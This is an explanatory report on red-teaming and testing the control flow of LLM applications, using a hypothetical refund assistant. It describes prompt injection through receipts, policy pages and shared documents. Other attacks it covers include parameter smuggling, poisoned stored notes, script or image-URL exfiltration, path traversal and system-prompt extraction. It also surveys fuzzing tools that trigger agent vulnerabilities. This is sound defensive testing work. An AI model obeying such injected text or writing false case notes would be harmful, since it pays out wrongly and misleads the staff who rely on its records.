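# Testing the control flow of enterprise LLM applications for risky or misaligned responses

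## How does a model's response become a business action?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in reply to text and, in newer versions, images. Companies now build these models into the software that handles refunds, customer records, email, payments and program code. An LLM application consists of the software that sends text to a model and uses the response, together with the code, data and people around it. Its control flow is the order in which its steps run and the conditions that decide which step comes next. Testing the control flow means following a response from the model to whatever it changes in the business, and finding out what happens along the way when the response is wrong.

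Testing the control flow of LLM applications has no standard of its own. Testers borrow from business-logic testing, which looks for permitted steps that together produce a forbidden result, and from threat modelling, which lists in advance what could go wrong in a design. They also borrow from taint analysis, which tracks untrusted data through a program, and from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, as an adversary or a careless user might.

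Testers look for misaligned responses, which depart from what the application's owner intended or what its rules allow. A response counts as misaligned whatever the cause, whether a blurred photograph, a badly worded policy or a customer's trick. Separate tests check whether the response also exposes a security vulnerability.

### A refund assistant and its parts

For example, a retailer might run a refund assistant. A customer sends a message about a faulty kettle and uploads a photo of the receipt. The application's code fetches the retailer's refund policy from a web page and sends it to the model with the message, the photo and a set of standing instructions. The model returns a decision, an amount in dollars and a short case note. The code automatically pays approved refunds of up to $100, and a clerk has to approve anything higher. The code also stores the case note in the customer's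 record, where another model later reads it, for instance to summarise the customer's history.

In outline, the part that follows the model's response looks like this:

```
if decision == "approve" and amount <= 100:
    pay(customer, amount)
elif decision == "approve":
    send_to_clerk(customer, amount, note)
else:
    refuse(customer)
save_to_record(customer, note)
```

The retailer's developers supply the standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, which go to the model with every request. The policy page is a retrieved document, which the code looks up when needed, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Any place from which text enters the model's input is a source, including the customer's message, the receipt and the policy page. The model receives text from these sources together with the system prompt, and it cannot reliably distinguish the retailer's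 instructions from a sentence printed on a receipt. This weakness makes prompt injection possible, in which text makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend.

The model works alongside ordinary code, staff and the tools it can operate (here the payment function and the customer database). The retailer's business rules (its limits and procedures) are spread unevenly across these parts. The $100 limit is a line of code, but a rule that customers must return goods within 30 days might exist only as a sentence on the policy page. In that case, enforcement depends entirely on how the model interprets that sentence.

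In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the same parts into three layers. The outermost is a shell of interfaces, tool modules, retry mechanisms and screens for human reviewers. Inside it, an orchestration layer composes the prompt and tracks the task's progress. The model is at the centre, with its settings and built-in safety mechanisms. Behaviour becomes less predictable, and testing takes more resources, from the shell inwards. Ma and colleagues add that many faults span more than one layer. For example, a formatting error in the shell can lead the orchestration layer to build a faulty prompt, which the model then answers. The system misbehaves even though every part after the shell worked correctly. In the refund assistant, a policy page that loads without its table of exclusions would be a fault of this kind.

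### Four ways a response takes effect

A response is only text until something outside the model uses it. The point where it causes an effect is called a sink. Between the response and the sink there may be a check, which is a step that can stop or change the action. Code, another model or a person can perform the check.

Often a person reads the response and acts on it. The clerk sees a recommendation to approve $240, with a case note, and presses a button. How useful the clerk is as a check depends on what the clerk looks at. The clerk can catch a misread figure by opening the photograph and comparing the totals, but a clerk who reads only the case note is relying on the model's own account of its decision.

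Code may also branch on the response without anyone reading it. In the refund assistant, the amount sets the payment and also determines whether a clerk sees the case. Suppose a customer returns a $184 coat two months too late. The model should refuse, but it overlooks the date, approves the refund and misreads the total as $84. Because of the misread total, the case never reaches the clerk, who might have noticed the date. A tester who examined the policy mistake and the reading mistake separately would probably rate both as minor.

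A response can fill in the parameters of a tool call, which is a model's structured request that the application run a function. If the retailer rebuilt its assistant so that the model requested refunds through tool calls, the response would supply the order number, the sum and the account. A format check would accept any well-formed order number, even another customer's. An application is an agent if the model chooses each next step, usually by making tool calls in a loop. An agent's developers still write the functions, but the model chooses the order in which they run.

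In the remaining route, which security engineers have known longest, the response itself runs. A database executes a query that the model wrote, a server executes generated code, or a browser displays the response as a web page with working links. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, covers this case in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. It uses the term for applications that pass a model's output to other components without enough validation or cleaning. OWASP reasons that whoever can influence the prompt can influence the output, so an application that passes the output on unchecked comes close to giving users indirect access to functions they were never meant to have. If the clerk's screen displays case notes as web content, a customer might induce the model to copy a piece of script into the note,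 and the clerk's browser would run it under the clerk's login, an attack known as cross-site scripting. A related attack makes the company's server send a request to an address the attacker chooses.

The case note also shows that a response can have a delayed effect. The note does nothing on the day of the refund, but weeks later another model reads it and uses it as a source. If the note wrongly records that this customer may claim refunds without a receipt, the second model has no evidence that this is wrong. Tests that end at the payment will miss this later effect.

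It is hard to measure how much these routes matter in practice, but OWASP's ranking of risks gives some indication. The latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in August (OWASP, 2026), is the first to use incident records. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), practitioners' votes made up 75% of the weighting and data from 6,639 incidents made up 25%. Excessive agency, the risk of giving a system too much power to act on its own, rose to third place, and the votes and incident data agreed. Misinformation, which covers wrong or unsupported output that looks believable, rose two places because it ranked near the top in the incident data, although voters had ranked it near the bottom. The project's leads said it was important because model outputs are used to drive tool calls and authorise actions. Improper output handling fell from fifth place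 to tenth.

This is weak evidence that a plausible wrong answer, in a system with the power to act on it, now does more damage than a response containing hostile code. Three quarters of the ranking is opinion, and the incidents come from public databases, where a quiet overpayment by a refund system would seldom appear. OWASP partly attributes the small number of recorded prompt injections to companies' efforts to block them, so the incident count depends on how well companies defend against an attack as well as how dangerous it is.

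### Business-logic testing, with and without a model

Software was failing to enforce business rules long before language models existed, often while every component worked as designed. OWASP's Web Security Testing Guide, a general manual for testing web applications, has a chapter on these failures. In one example, a shopper starts a purchase, receives loyalty points, and then cancels. Both steps are allowed, but the shopper keeps the points without buying anything. The chapter's tests include trying to skip steps in a workflow, use a function more often than the rules permit, exploit the timing of a process, and submit values that are well formed but make no business sense. Automated scanners help little because they have no information about what the business intended.

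A customer who is owed $180 for two items could file two claims of $90. Both claims are genuine and under the $100 limit, so the retailer pays $180 without a clerk seeing either one. The refund desk would have the same flaw if it used a plain web form instead of a model. To find the flaw, a tester compares the intended rule (probably "a clerk sees any customer who gets more than $100 back") with the rule in the code ("a clerk sees any single claim above $100"), then looks for a sequence of valid steps that follows the coded rule but breaks the intended one.

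That method relies on two properties of ordinary code: the tester can read the conditions, and the same input nearly always leads to the same branch, so one test is enough to show what the code does with that input. A model weakens both. The refund assistant's code still contains the comparison with $100, but the model decides whether to approve a claim by interpreting a policy written in English, and no line of code defines when a scuffed shoe counts as faulty. Ma and colleagues write that the outputs of LLM applications depend jointly on the prompt, the context and the model version, and that small changes in wording can noticeably alter the result. A claim that the assistant refuses today may succeed tomorrow because the customer wrote "broken" instead of "damaged", or for no identifiable reason, so a single passed test proves much less than it would for a web form.

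More people can also influence the branch. On a web form, the customer supplies values and the code decides what to do with them. In the refund assistant, the decision depends partly on the customer's prose and any text on the receipt. Someone can try to break the rule by arguing, pleading or hiding instructions in an image, without skipping a step or forging a request. The rule can also break when nobody is trying to break it, as happened with the coat.

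Ma and colleagues argue that conventional unit and integration tests work unchanged on the shell, where the code remains deterministic, while tests of the orchestration layer need new measures of whether an output's meaning is acceptable. To test the payment code, a tester can replace the model with a stub that returns fixed values, such as $100.00, $100.01, a negative amount, an empty field and the word "ninety". Each of these tests has a definite right answer. They show what the code does with a given response, but measuring how often the model produces that response requires repeated trials with the model in place.

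### Where OWASP places this work

Testing guides differ in how far they follow a response. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates output testing from component testing. Output testing treats the application as a black box and checks whether its overall behaviour meets expectations. Component testing examines the application's internal parts when the results fall short. The kit draws on a pilot with more than 30 companies. It deals mainly with applications that generate text, such as question answering and summarising, and lists agents as a topic for later versions. IMDA presents its tests as a complement to ordinary unit, integration and system testing. A retailer that used only the kit would learn a lot about the assistant's answers but little about the payments that follow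 from them.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (January 2025) goes further downstream, covering model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and runtime behaviour analysis. Its detailed plan turns these areas into four phases, each with a checklist.

The model phase tests the model alone for bias, robustness and how easily a user can persuade it to act against its training. The implementation phase covers the guardrails around the model, including the system prompt, content filters and the documents that the application retrieves. For the refund assistant, this would include trying to plant a false policy page among those documents. The system phase examines the deployed application, including vulnerable components other than the model, the supply chain, and how the model interacts with the rest of the system, including any excessive agency. The runtime phase covers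 people, agents and business processes in live operation. OWASP lists four tasks for this phase under "business process integration", which might look as follows for the refund assistant.

- Disrupting the hand-off between the AI and human operators: does a $240 claim still reach the clerk if the customer withdraws it and files it again while it waits in the queue?
- Provoking race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two parallel steps finishes first: can the assistant approve $95 on a new message while the clerk is refusing the same claim?
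- Finding unauthorised gains in privilege through a chain of processes: does the second model treat a case note that mentions a manager's approval as if it were the approval?
- Testing boundary conditions in automated decisions: what happens at exactly $100, or when the receipt is in another currency?

The runtime phase also includes tests of whether staff trust the system too much, whether a bad output spreads into dependent systems, and whether an investigator can trace an action back to the inputs that led to it. But control-flow testing also involves other phases. The payment code belongs to the system phase and the policy page to the implementation phase, so a tester who follows one refund from end to end needs at least three of the four checklists.

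OWASP also broadens the definition of an adversary to include the model and its output. In conventional security testing, the adversary is a person with a goal, but the broader definition does not assume that the model has one. Under the broader definition, testers treat every response as untrusted data and include cases in which the customer is honest and the documents are genuine but the answer is still wrong. Under the conventional definition, the refund for the coat would be a quality problem outside the security testers' responsibility.

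OWASP acknowledges that the wider definition makes testing harder. When a model is right more than 90% of the time, testers cannot tell from one bad result whether they have seen an ordinary error or damage caused by an attacker. The guide therefore uses repeated trials and statistical thresholds instead of a simple pass or fail.

The guide gives little procedural detail. Each business-process task is a single line, and OWASP describes the contents as a concise list of techniques rather than a worked-out methodology. OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Manual is a more detailed successor. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, reported in July that version 1.0 was open for public comment. According to NeuralTrust, the manual replaces the guide's four phases with eight, which follow the order of an engagement from planning to remediation. None of the eight is named for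 business processes. The closest in purpose is surface mapping, in which testers chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system, along with its data flows, trust boundaries and guardrails, before they attack anything.

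## How do testers map the control flow and find the dangerous points?

Testers map an application before they attack it because they need to know which wrong responses would matter. The refund assistant could misspell customers' names repeatedly at little cost to the retailer, but a single wrong figure in the amount field would make the retailer pay the wrong refund. The map lists the sources, the sinks, the paths between them and any checks along those paths.

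Testers need more than a customer's login to map the control flow. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, Brauchler (2024) of the security consultancy NCC Group advised companies to give testers the architecture documents, especially those for the systems upstream and downstream of the model, along with the expected data formats and the initial prompts. He recommended this mainly because models respond slowly and inconsistently, someone has to read the output, and interviewing the architect can settle some questions with less effort than an attack.

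### Drawing the map

The tester first lists the sources of text that can reach the model and notes who can change each one. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an online guide, tells testers to list every external input, including retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents. Often, more people can change this text than the developers expect. Harang (2024), in *Practical LLM Security*, a talk about a year of security reviews at NVIDIA, counts anyone who can get content into a model's prompt as an attacker. In one of his cases, the attacker silently shared a malicious Google document with the victim, whose assistant searched shared files as well as the victim's own.

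The tester then lists the sinks and records what each would do with the worst response it accepts, regardless of the prompt's instructions. If a payment function has no limit of its own, its worst effect is an empty account, even if the system prompt sets a limit of $100. Harang adds that testers should look for every place where data leaves the system, since some of these don't look like outputs. In his example, a manager asks a cloud-hosted model to summarise private notes on job interviews. The summary is fine, but the service logs the prompt and the response, so anyone with access to the logs can read long passages of the notes.

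Then the tester draws the paths from sources to sinks. In ordinary code, the tester can follow a value from line to line, but no one can trace which sentence in a model's prompt produced which word of its response. Testers therefore assume that any source in the prompt can influence any part of the response, so a model call with four sources and five sinks has 20 paths. If a sink stores text that a model reads later, the tester also draws an arrow from that sink back to the sources.

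The tester marks the checks on each path, but does not count instructions in the system prompt as checks. OWASP AI Exchange warns that controls that exist only in a system prompt do not hold against prompt injection. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that agent developers often rely on such instructions even where a check in code would work. For example, the prompt for one agent, TaskWeaver, included an instruction for its planner to reject requests with potential security risks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues exploited 34 vulnerabilities in 14 open-source agents, and for 14 of those vulnerabilities they added simple prompt injections to get past this kind of defence.

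A check in code can fail too, so the tester has to read it. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in gpt-engineer, a program that lets a model edit files. To confine the model to one folder, the program put the folder's name in front of every file path. But a path may contain "../", which means "go up one folder", and the program added the name before the operating system worked out where the path led. A model could therefore write outside the folder with a path that seemed to start inside it.

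The tester also notes the identity each action runs under. A customer who steers the model gains no new access if a database query runs with the customer's own permissions, but can reach every record if the query runs under a service account that can read them all. Brauchler advises companies to restrict a model's capabilities to those of the user it is serving.

Finally, the tester ranks the paths by how bad the worst effect is and how little would prevent it. For agents, OWASP AI Exchange suggests considering how much the system does on its own, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. It gives no formula for combining these factors, so two competent testers may rank the same paths differently. It also asks testers to report anything they left untested as a separate finding.

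### Putting a hostile stranger in the model's place

Brauchler calls his method Models-As-Threat-Actors (MATA). Wherever untrusted text can reach a model, the tester treats the model itself as hostile.

Brauchler starts from a simple architecture in which a server holds protected data behind an internal interface. Users reach that interface only through a public one, which limits what each of them can see, but the model reaches it directly. Suppose the model compares financial records and can read several users' data at once. An attacker who steers the model can then get records that the public interface would have withheld. Brauchler also examines the other things the model can access, including secrets in its prompt and the functions it can call, and concludes that all of them are open to known attacks. Designers should therefore not give a model access to anything they would withhold from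 an attacker.

To apply this to the refund assistant, a tester imagines a hostile stranger in the model's place, with the same access. The stranger could approve any claim, choose any amount and write anything in the case note, but could not send the money to someone else, because the code supplies the customer's identity. If the retailer rebuilt the assistant around tool calls, the stranger would also choose the order number and the account, so the worst outcome would be a payment to anyone rather than an undeserved refund to the customer. The developers might see the change as a minor cleanup, since the prompt and the policy would stay the same.

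Brauchler also catalogues more than 20 ways to attack such systems, and several of them concern control flow:

- Persistent world corruption: an attacker writes text that the model later reads on behalf of another user, such as a forum comment that distorts a summary of the thread.
- Format corruption: the response breaks the format that the next program expects. A single extra comma can shift the columns of a spreadsheet file.
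- Parameter smuggling: the attacker types something that looks like one of the application's own fields. If the refund assistant's prompt listed the purchase date on a line of its own, a customer could add a second such line to the message.

The method also applies when there is no attacker. Brauchler gives the example of a factory where a model stops production if it detects a threat to life. A faulty model could leave dangerous machines running, or stop them so often that the factory loses hours of work. He would keep the model and add ordinary code that halts production under conditions already known to be dangerous. That code guards against missed dangers, the worse of the two errors, and the factory can adjust the model to reduce needless stoppages. A tester can compare the two errors at any decision point by asking how much harm a wrong yes or a wrong no would cause.

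MATA is weak when the model's job is itself dangerous. A retailer would never let a hostile stranger pay refunds, but paying refunds is the assistant's job, so the retailer cannot fully follow Brauchler's rule. Brauchler accepts that the safest design, in which a model only returns text to the user who asked, is too limited to last. The retailer can still ask how much it is prepared to lose to a hostile payer before someone notices. The $100 limit does not cap that total, as the customer with two $90 claims showed.

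### Why paths multiply with autonomy

A tester can draw every path through an application with a fixed sequence of steps, but this becomes impossible once the model chooses the steps. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, published in February 2025, sorts applications into four levels by how much the model controls what happens after a user's request.

At level 0, one request leads to one model call. At level 1, it leads to several calls in an order the developers fixed in advance, so there is exactly one path. At level 2, the model's output selects a branch at fixed decision points, and the workflow never loops back. With *d* decision points and at most *b* branches at each, there are at most *b*<sup>*d*</sup> paths. Three decisions with three options each give at most 27 paths, which a tester can go through in an afternoon.

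At level 3, the model freely decides whether to call a tool, which one to call, how to revise its plan and when to stop. The workflow now contains a loop, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with five tools can make ten calls in 5<sup>10</sup> (9,765,625) different sequences, without counting the different inputs it could give each tool. The definition also sets no limit on the number of calls.

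Testers of ordinary software often measure their progress by the share of code branches that their tests have run. *VeriGrey* (2026), which describes a tool for testing agents, argues that this measure works poorly for agents because the branches do not represent their behaviours. An agent's code runs the same few lines whether it is passing on a harmless tool call or a disastrous one.

NVIDIA proposes taint tracing instead. The application marks a run as tainted once untrusted data enters it, then blocks sensitive tools for the rest of the run or asks a person to authorise each use. At levels 1 and 2, a tester can work out in advance which steps the taint will reach. At level 3, the loop can carry the taint to any later step, so the map is only a list of sources of untrusted text and a list of sensitive tools. The tester assumes that any source can reach any tool.

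NVIDIA stresses that a higher level makes a system less predictable but not necessarily riskier, because most of the risk lies in the tools. An agent that loops freely but cannot do anything sensitive may be fairly safe if something validates its output before use. Without sensitive tools, according to NVIDIA, the main danger is misinformation. But misinformation can still lead to harmful actions in a business where staff act on what they read. If a false case note leads a clerk to approve a $240 refund, the result is the same as if the agent had issued the refund through a payment tool.

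The refund assistant also doesn't fit neatly into one level. It makes one model call per claim, which suggests level 0, but the response selects one of three branches, as at level 2. The levels describe what follows a single request, but the case note affects a later request, when the second model reads it. A workflow can therefore have a loop through its database even if no single request contains a loop. To find such a loop, the tester has to track what the application stores as well as what it does.

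### Three weaknesses that keep coming back

Testers look for some kinds of sink first because they turn up so often. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (October 2025) reports the three most significant findings from NVIDIA's assessments of dozens of AI applications.

The first sink is a function that executes code written by the model. Developers often add one to draw charts, then extend it to calculations, database queries or data analysis. Anyone who can steer the model's response can then run commands on the server, unless the developers have isolated the code properly. A tester can find it by searching the source code for `exec` and `eval`, two Python functions that run text as code. The search has to include the application's libraries, since the call may be several layers down.

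The second concerns retrieval, which appears at both ends of the map. At the sink end, the answer may reveal documents the user has no right to open. NVIDIA traces this to wrong permissions on the original documents, an application that reads them all under one powerful account, and delays in copying permission changes to the retrieval store. At the source end, too many people can often write to that store. If it includes a user's email, anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model.

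The third is a screen that displays the response as active content. A response can include an image whose web address points to an attacker's server and contains private data. The browser requests the image automatically, which puts the data in the attacker's server logs. Security researchers have known about this since mid-2023, and NVIDIA's team still finds it.

NVIDIA does not say how often each weakness occurred, and the list reflects what a security team looks for. Harang's talk leaves out ethics, fairness and trustworthiness, which he considers important but outside what he means by security. A refund that breaks the retailer's policy but gives no one unauthorized access to the system would probably not make such a list, however much it cost.

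For the refund assistant, the list leaves two questions: who can edit the policy page, and whether the clerk's screen displays case notes as web content. The assistant does not run code written by the model, and it does not matter who reads the policy page because it is public.

### The refund assistant's map

Five sources feed the assistant's two models. The last of them feeds only the second model, which summarises the customer's history for staff.

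| Source | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The retailer's developers |
| Policy page | The web team, and anyone who breaks into the site's editing system |
| Customer's message | The customer |
| Photo of the receipt | The customer, who can edit the image before uploading it |
| Stored case notes | The first model, and therefore anyone who can write to a source above |

The sinks need more columns. The table assumes that the assistant pays refunds and updates records under its own service accounts, and that the retailer logs the assistant's prompts and responses.

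| Sink | Check before it | Acts under | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic payment | Code compares the amount with $100 | Assistant's payment account | Repeated refunds of up to $100 to a customer who is owed nothing |
| Clerk's queue | The clerk | Clerk's login | The clerk approves a large refund because of a false note, or a script in the note runs with the clerk's access |
| Refusal | None | Assistant's messaging account | A customer who is owed money goes without, and nobody at the retailer finds out |
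| Customer's record | None | Assistant's database account | A false statement stays on file, where staff and the second model rely on it |
| Second model's summary | Whoever reads it | That person's login | Staff decide later claims on a false history |
| Log of prompts and responses | None | Logging service | Employees with no right to see customer records read messages and receipts |

The only check on automatic payments is weaker than it looks, because the model supplies the amount that the code compares with $100. That is why the refund for the coat passed the check.

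The first model has four sources and five direct sinks, so there are 20 paths before the tester follows the case note any further. Many of them share a route and need no separate test. A reasonable ranking of the rest would be:

1. From the customer's message or receipt, through the case note and the second model's summary, to a decision on a later claim.
2. From the message or receipt, through the decision and the amount, to an automatic payment.
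3. From the policy page, through the decision, to automatic payments on every claim.
4. From any source to a wrongful refusal.
5. From the message or receipt, through the case note, to a clerk who approves more than $100.

The delayed path comes first because almost nothing blocks it. The last line of the code saves the note whichever branch the claim took, so even a refused claim leaves one. A customer could file a hopeless claim, fill the message with references to a manager's promise, accept the refusal and come back a month later, when the promise might have become part of the customer's history. The second model never receives the original message, and the employee who reads its summary sees neither the message nor the note. The path also meets three of OWASP AI Exchange's four criteria, since the note is saved without human involvement, persists across sessions and spreads to another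 model.

A tester could fairly argue that the automatic payment should come first because it loses money today. Whether it should depends on how staff use the summary. If nobody consults the summary when deciding a claim, the path through the note only leads to a slightly inaccurate file and drops to the bottom of the list. The code doesn't show how staff use it, so the tester has to ask at the service desk.

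The policy page ranks third even though only trusted staff can edit it. An attacker would have to break in, but the page could also accidentally load without its table of exclusions, and the application would then process every claim that day under the wrong policy. Testers therefore have to consider mistakes as well as break-ins when they judge how easily something could go wrong.

A map made only for security would probably leave out the wrongful refusal, because no attacker gains from it. But it is still a misaligned response, and there is no check for it. Some customers will complain and reveal a few cases, but the retailer would learn nothing about those who gave up.

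The ranking of the script in the case note depends on how the clerk's screen displays notes, which a developer can quickly confirm. If the screen shows notes as plain text, the script does nothing and the tester can cross the path off the list. If it shows them as web content, the path goes to the top, because the script could do anything the clerk can do.

### Automating the search

Mapping the refund assistant by hand takes perhaps a day. An agent with 50 tools would take far longer, so researchers have tried to automate the work with taint analysis. An ordinary taint analyser warns when untrusted data can reach a dangerous function without passing through code that cleans it.

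The model call breaks this chain. According to *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), the widely used analysers CodeQL and Semgrep treat a model call's return value as opaque and never mark it as a source, so they lose track of tainted text once it enters the model.

LLMSmith, an early tool from Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, sidestepped the problem by following function calls instead of data. It searched the source code of frameworks, the libraries on which developers build LLM applications, for any chain of calls that led from a function open to users to one that executes code. Its developers then attacked applications that might be affected by writing prompts to them. (RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's server.)

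AgentFuzz, a tool that Liu, Zhang and colleagues built, tests a running agent by fuzzing, which means generating large numbers of inputs to find one that causes a failure. The tool finds a dangerous function in the agent's code, and a language model uses the names of the surrounding functions to write a request that should lead the agent to call it. A language model writes the request because altering bytes at random, as ordinary fuzzers do, would turn a prompt into gibberish. AgentFuzz runs the request, measures how close the agent came to the function, and rewrites the request to get closer. Once a request reaches the function, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless command such as `print(1)` and checks whether the command arrives intact.

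TaintP2X, by He and colleagues, also uses taint analysis but starts the taint at the model's response. It lists 97 programming interfaces through which applications call models and 236 dangerous functions that might receive the response. A language model then reviews each suspicious path and discards those where the user cannot influence the prompt or the code cleans the response properly. The full review cut false alarms from 168 to 36 but also cut correct alarms from 95 to 78.

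*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for dangers that arise only when an agent combines tools. An agent might search the web for a software patch, download it, save it as a file and run it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger run code through a web page. ChainFuzzer works backwards from each dangerous tool to the tools that could feed it data, including those that pass data through a file or a database record. It then generates prompts to make the agent follow the whole chain. These prompts worked 27% of the time at first, and 95% after ChainFuzzer repaired them based on where each run went wrong.

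| Tool | Tested on | Found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith, by Liu, Deng and colleagues | 11 frameworks and 51 applications | 20 vulnerabilities in the frameworks, and working attacks on 17 applications | 13.7% of call chains by its developers' count |
| AgentFuzz, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 20 agents | 34 vulnerabilities in 14 agents | None of the 34 |
| TaintP2X, by He and colleagues | 4,772 code repositories | 101 suspicious paths in 75 projects | 36 of the 114 alarms that its developers classified |
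| ChainFuzzer, by Wu and colleagues | 20 agent applications with 998 tools | 365 vulnerabilities in 19 applications, of which 302 needed several tools | 8.5% of a hand-checked sample of tool chains |

The figures in the last column measure different things. AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer report a vulnerability only after triggering it, which removes most false alarms, while the other two tools infer problems from source code. Results also depend on the applications tested. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran LLMSmith on their 20 agents, it found 10 real vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms, so about 97% of its reports were wrong. Some flagged functions took values that no user could influence, and others were protected by checks that LLMSmith did not detect. It also matched function calls by name, which linked unrelated code.

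Comparisons between the tools are not much more reliable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 34 of 35 known vulnerabilities and LLMSmith found 10. He and colleagues assembled a different set of 35 and report that TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz only 7, largely because AgentFuzz could not run on many of the programs. Each new tool did best on the benchmark its own developers assembled. Outside confirmation is also patchy. He and colleagues reported 40 problems to the developers of the affected projects, who had confirmed seven by publication.

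AgentFuzz's near-perfect score comes from a set made up almost entirely of vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz had found. In a more revealing test, its developers read the code for 83 of the roughly 800 calls to dangerous functions that the tool had passed as safe, and found one that was vulnerable. That rate would mean about ten missed vulnerabilities in total, though a single case leaves the true number very uncertain. The missed vulnerability was in an agent called Devika, which stored the attacker's text and acted on it only in a later exchange. The top path on the refund assistant's map works the same way. Newer tools are starting to cover such delays, at least where the stored text ends up in a dangerous function. ChainFuzzer, for example, follows data through stored records.

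Tool developers are also starting to test for new kinds of harm. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (USENIX Security 2026) describes a fuzzer that looks for requests that make an agent use up its computing resources, and reports 36 such flaws in 16 of the 20 agents tested.

These tools would find little wrong with the refund assistant. They search for functions that run code, query databases, open files or fetch web addresses, and the retailer's `pay` function is not on their lists. If the retailer added it, the tool would report that payments depend on the model's response, which is what the retailer intended. Testers need to know whether the check between the response and the payment is adequate. A scanner can recognise code that strips commands out of text, but it cannot determine whether a limit of $100 per claim is enough when the retailer meant $100 per customer.

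Violations of rules written only in prose are even harder for a tool to detect. A fuzzer registers a success when its harmless command reaches the dangerous function. But if the policy page requires customers to return goods within 30 days and the model approves a refund for a coat after three months, no forbidden function runs and no suspicious text appears. The response is a well-formed approval with a plausible amount. To recognise it as wrong, the tool would need the policy, the date on the receipt and the retailer's view of exceptions.

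Code analysers also cover only the software, so they treat the case note as safely delivered once it appears as text in the clerk's queue. What happens next depends on whether the clerk opens the photograph, how many claims are waiting and how much the clerk has come to trust the assistant. Testers learn these things by watching people work. Under OWASP AI Exchange's rule on coverage, a retailer that relied only on scanners would have to report its payment decisions, refusals and clerks as untested.

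## How is a test at one of these points run and scored?

A tester checks each path on the refund assistant's map in two ways. In a substitution test, the tester replaces the model's response with a harmful one to see whether the rest of the application stops it. In a live test, the tester runs the real model on realistic requests and counts the bad outcomes to estimate how often the model produces a harmful response.

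### Substitution tests

The most revealing substitutes look ordinary but are wrong. For the coat that came back two months late, the tester could give the code an approval, an amount of $84 and the note "Coat, broken zip, within policy". The code pays, and because it does the same thing every time, one run is enough to show that nothing between the model and the payment would catch a late return. The finding still applies if the retailer switches models.

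For applications that act through tool calls, OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to check the validation of those calls without involving the model. The tester sends handmade calls directly to the access-control layer, or to the gateway that receives requests from other programs. If the retailer had rebuilt its assistant to use tool calls, the tester could log in as one dummy customer and request a refund on another customer's order. The payment service should refuse. If the tester made the same request through the chat window, the model would probably decline to make the call, and the tester wouldn't learn whether the payment service had its own check.

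Testers can use the same method on people. To test the clerk, they put a few false recommendations into the queue and count how many the clerk approves. A single false recommendation proves little because the clerk's attention varies. The results also depend on working conditions, so a fair test would include busy periods. OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing whether urgent wording, confusion or fatigue gets a bad request past a reviewer who would normally catch it.

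The tester should submit some honest claims before trying any attacks. A $60 claim that meets the policy should lead to a payment, and a $240 claim should reach the clerk. OWASP AI Exchange recommends this step because a tester who has never seen a control work normally can't tell whether an attack broke it. Honest claims also show whether the refund assistant is refusing every claim, which would let it pass many security tests.

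### Live tests

A live test has to reproduce production conditions. OWASP AI Exchange recommends using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and sending attacks through the application's own interface so that its filters apply. Text that reaches the model indirectly should arrive by its usual route. To test how the model responds to a false policy page, the tester puts the page where the application fetches it, confirms that the altered wording has reached the prompt, and then measures the response. Without that confirmation, a clean result might only mean that the page never loaded.

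Long conversations need separate test runs, since a model that resists a single message may give way later. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a constraint that holds on the first turn can fail by the tenth. A refund desk is likely to have long conversations, because customers who are owed nothing often argue.

A test's results apply only to the kinds of request it contains. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit*, by the security firm NVISO, describes a team that tested a chatbot against known tricks and then released it. The chatbot was supposed to keep its system prompt secret, but two days after the release a user extracted the prompt with a variation that the test suite did not contain. NVISO recommends setting bounds on acceptable behaviour and testing those, since no suite can list every possible input. A run is easier to repeat with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero (temperature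 controls how random the model's word choices are), but the model can still break a policy under these settings.

The two tests combine in a simple product:

chance of a harmful effect = chance of a harmful response × chance that the application lets it through

Suppose the model wrongly approves 1% of late returns in the live test, and the substitution test has shown that the code pays any approved claim of up to $100. For claims of that size, the chance of a wrong payment is also 1%. If a clerk saw every claim and caught four out of five mistakes, it would fall to 0.2%. But the second factor, the share of wrong responses that get through, has to be measured on the kinds of wrong response the model really produces. A clerk who catches four out of five planted errors may catch far fewer of the model's own errors if they come with persuasive case notes.

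Either test alone can mislead. A good live result may no longer hold after the retailer changes the prompt or the model, or after customers learn a new trick. A substitution test gives the same result for an error that happens once a year as for one that happens every hour. The refund assistant will always fail the substitution test where it depends on its model's judgement, as it does with faulty shoes, so the retailer has to decide from the live failure rate whether to keep using the assistant.

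### Scoring the records

The tester then has to decide what counts as a failure. A model's reply is a poor guide, because the assistant could write "I'm sorry, we can't refund this item" in a case note after the code has already paid the refund. OWASP AI Exchange notes that detecting downstream effects where they occur usually works better than scanning the model's output. For the refund assistant, the tester would check the payments and records.

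Before each run, the tester resets the database to a known state and writes down what it should contain afterwards. A script compares the two when the run ends. For the coat, the comparison might look like this:

| Record | Expected after the run | Found after a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | None | One payment of $84 |
| Clerk's queue | Empty | Empty |
| Customer's record | A note that the return was late | A note that the return met the policy |
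| Other customers' records | No change | No change |

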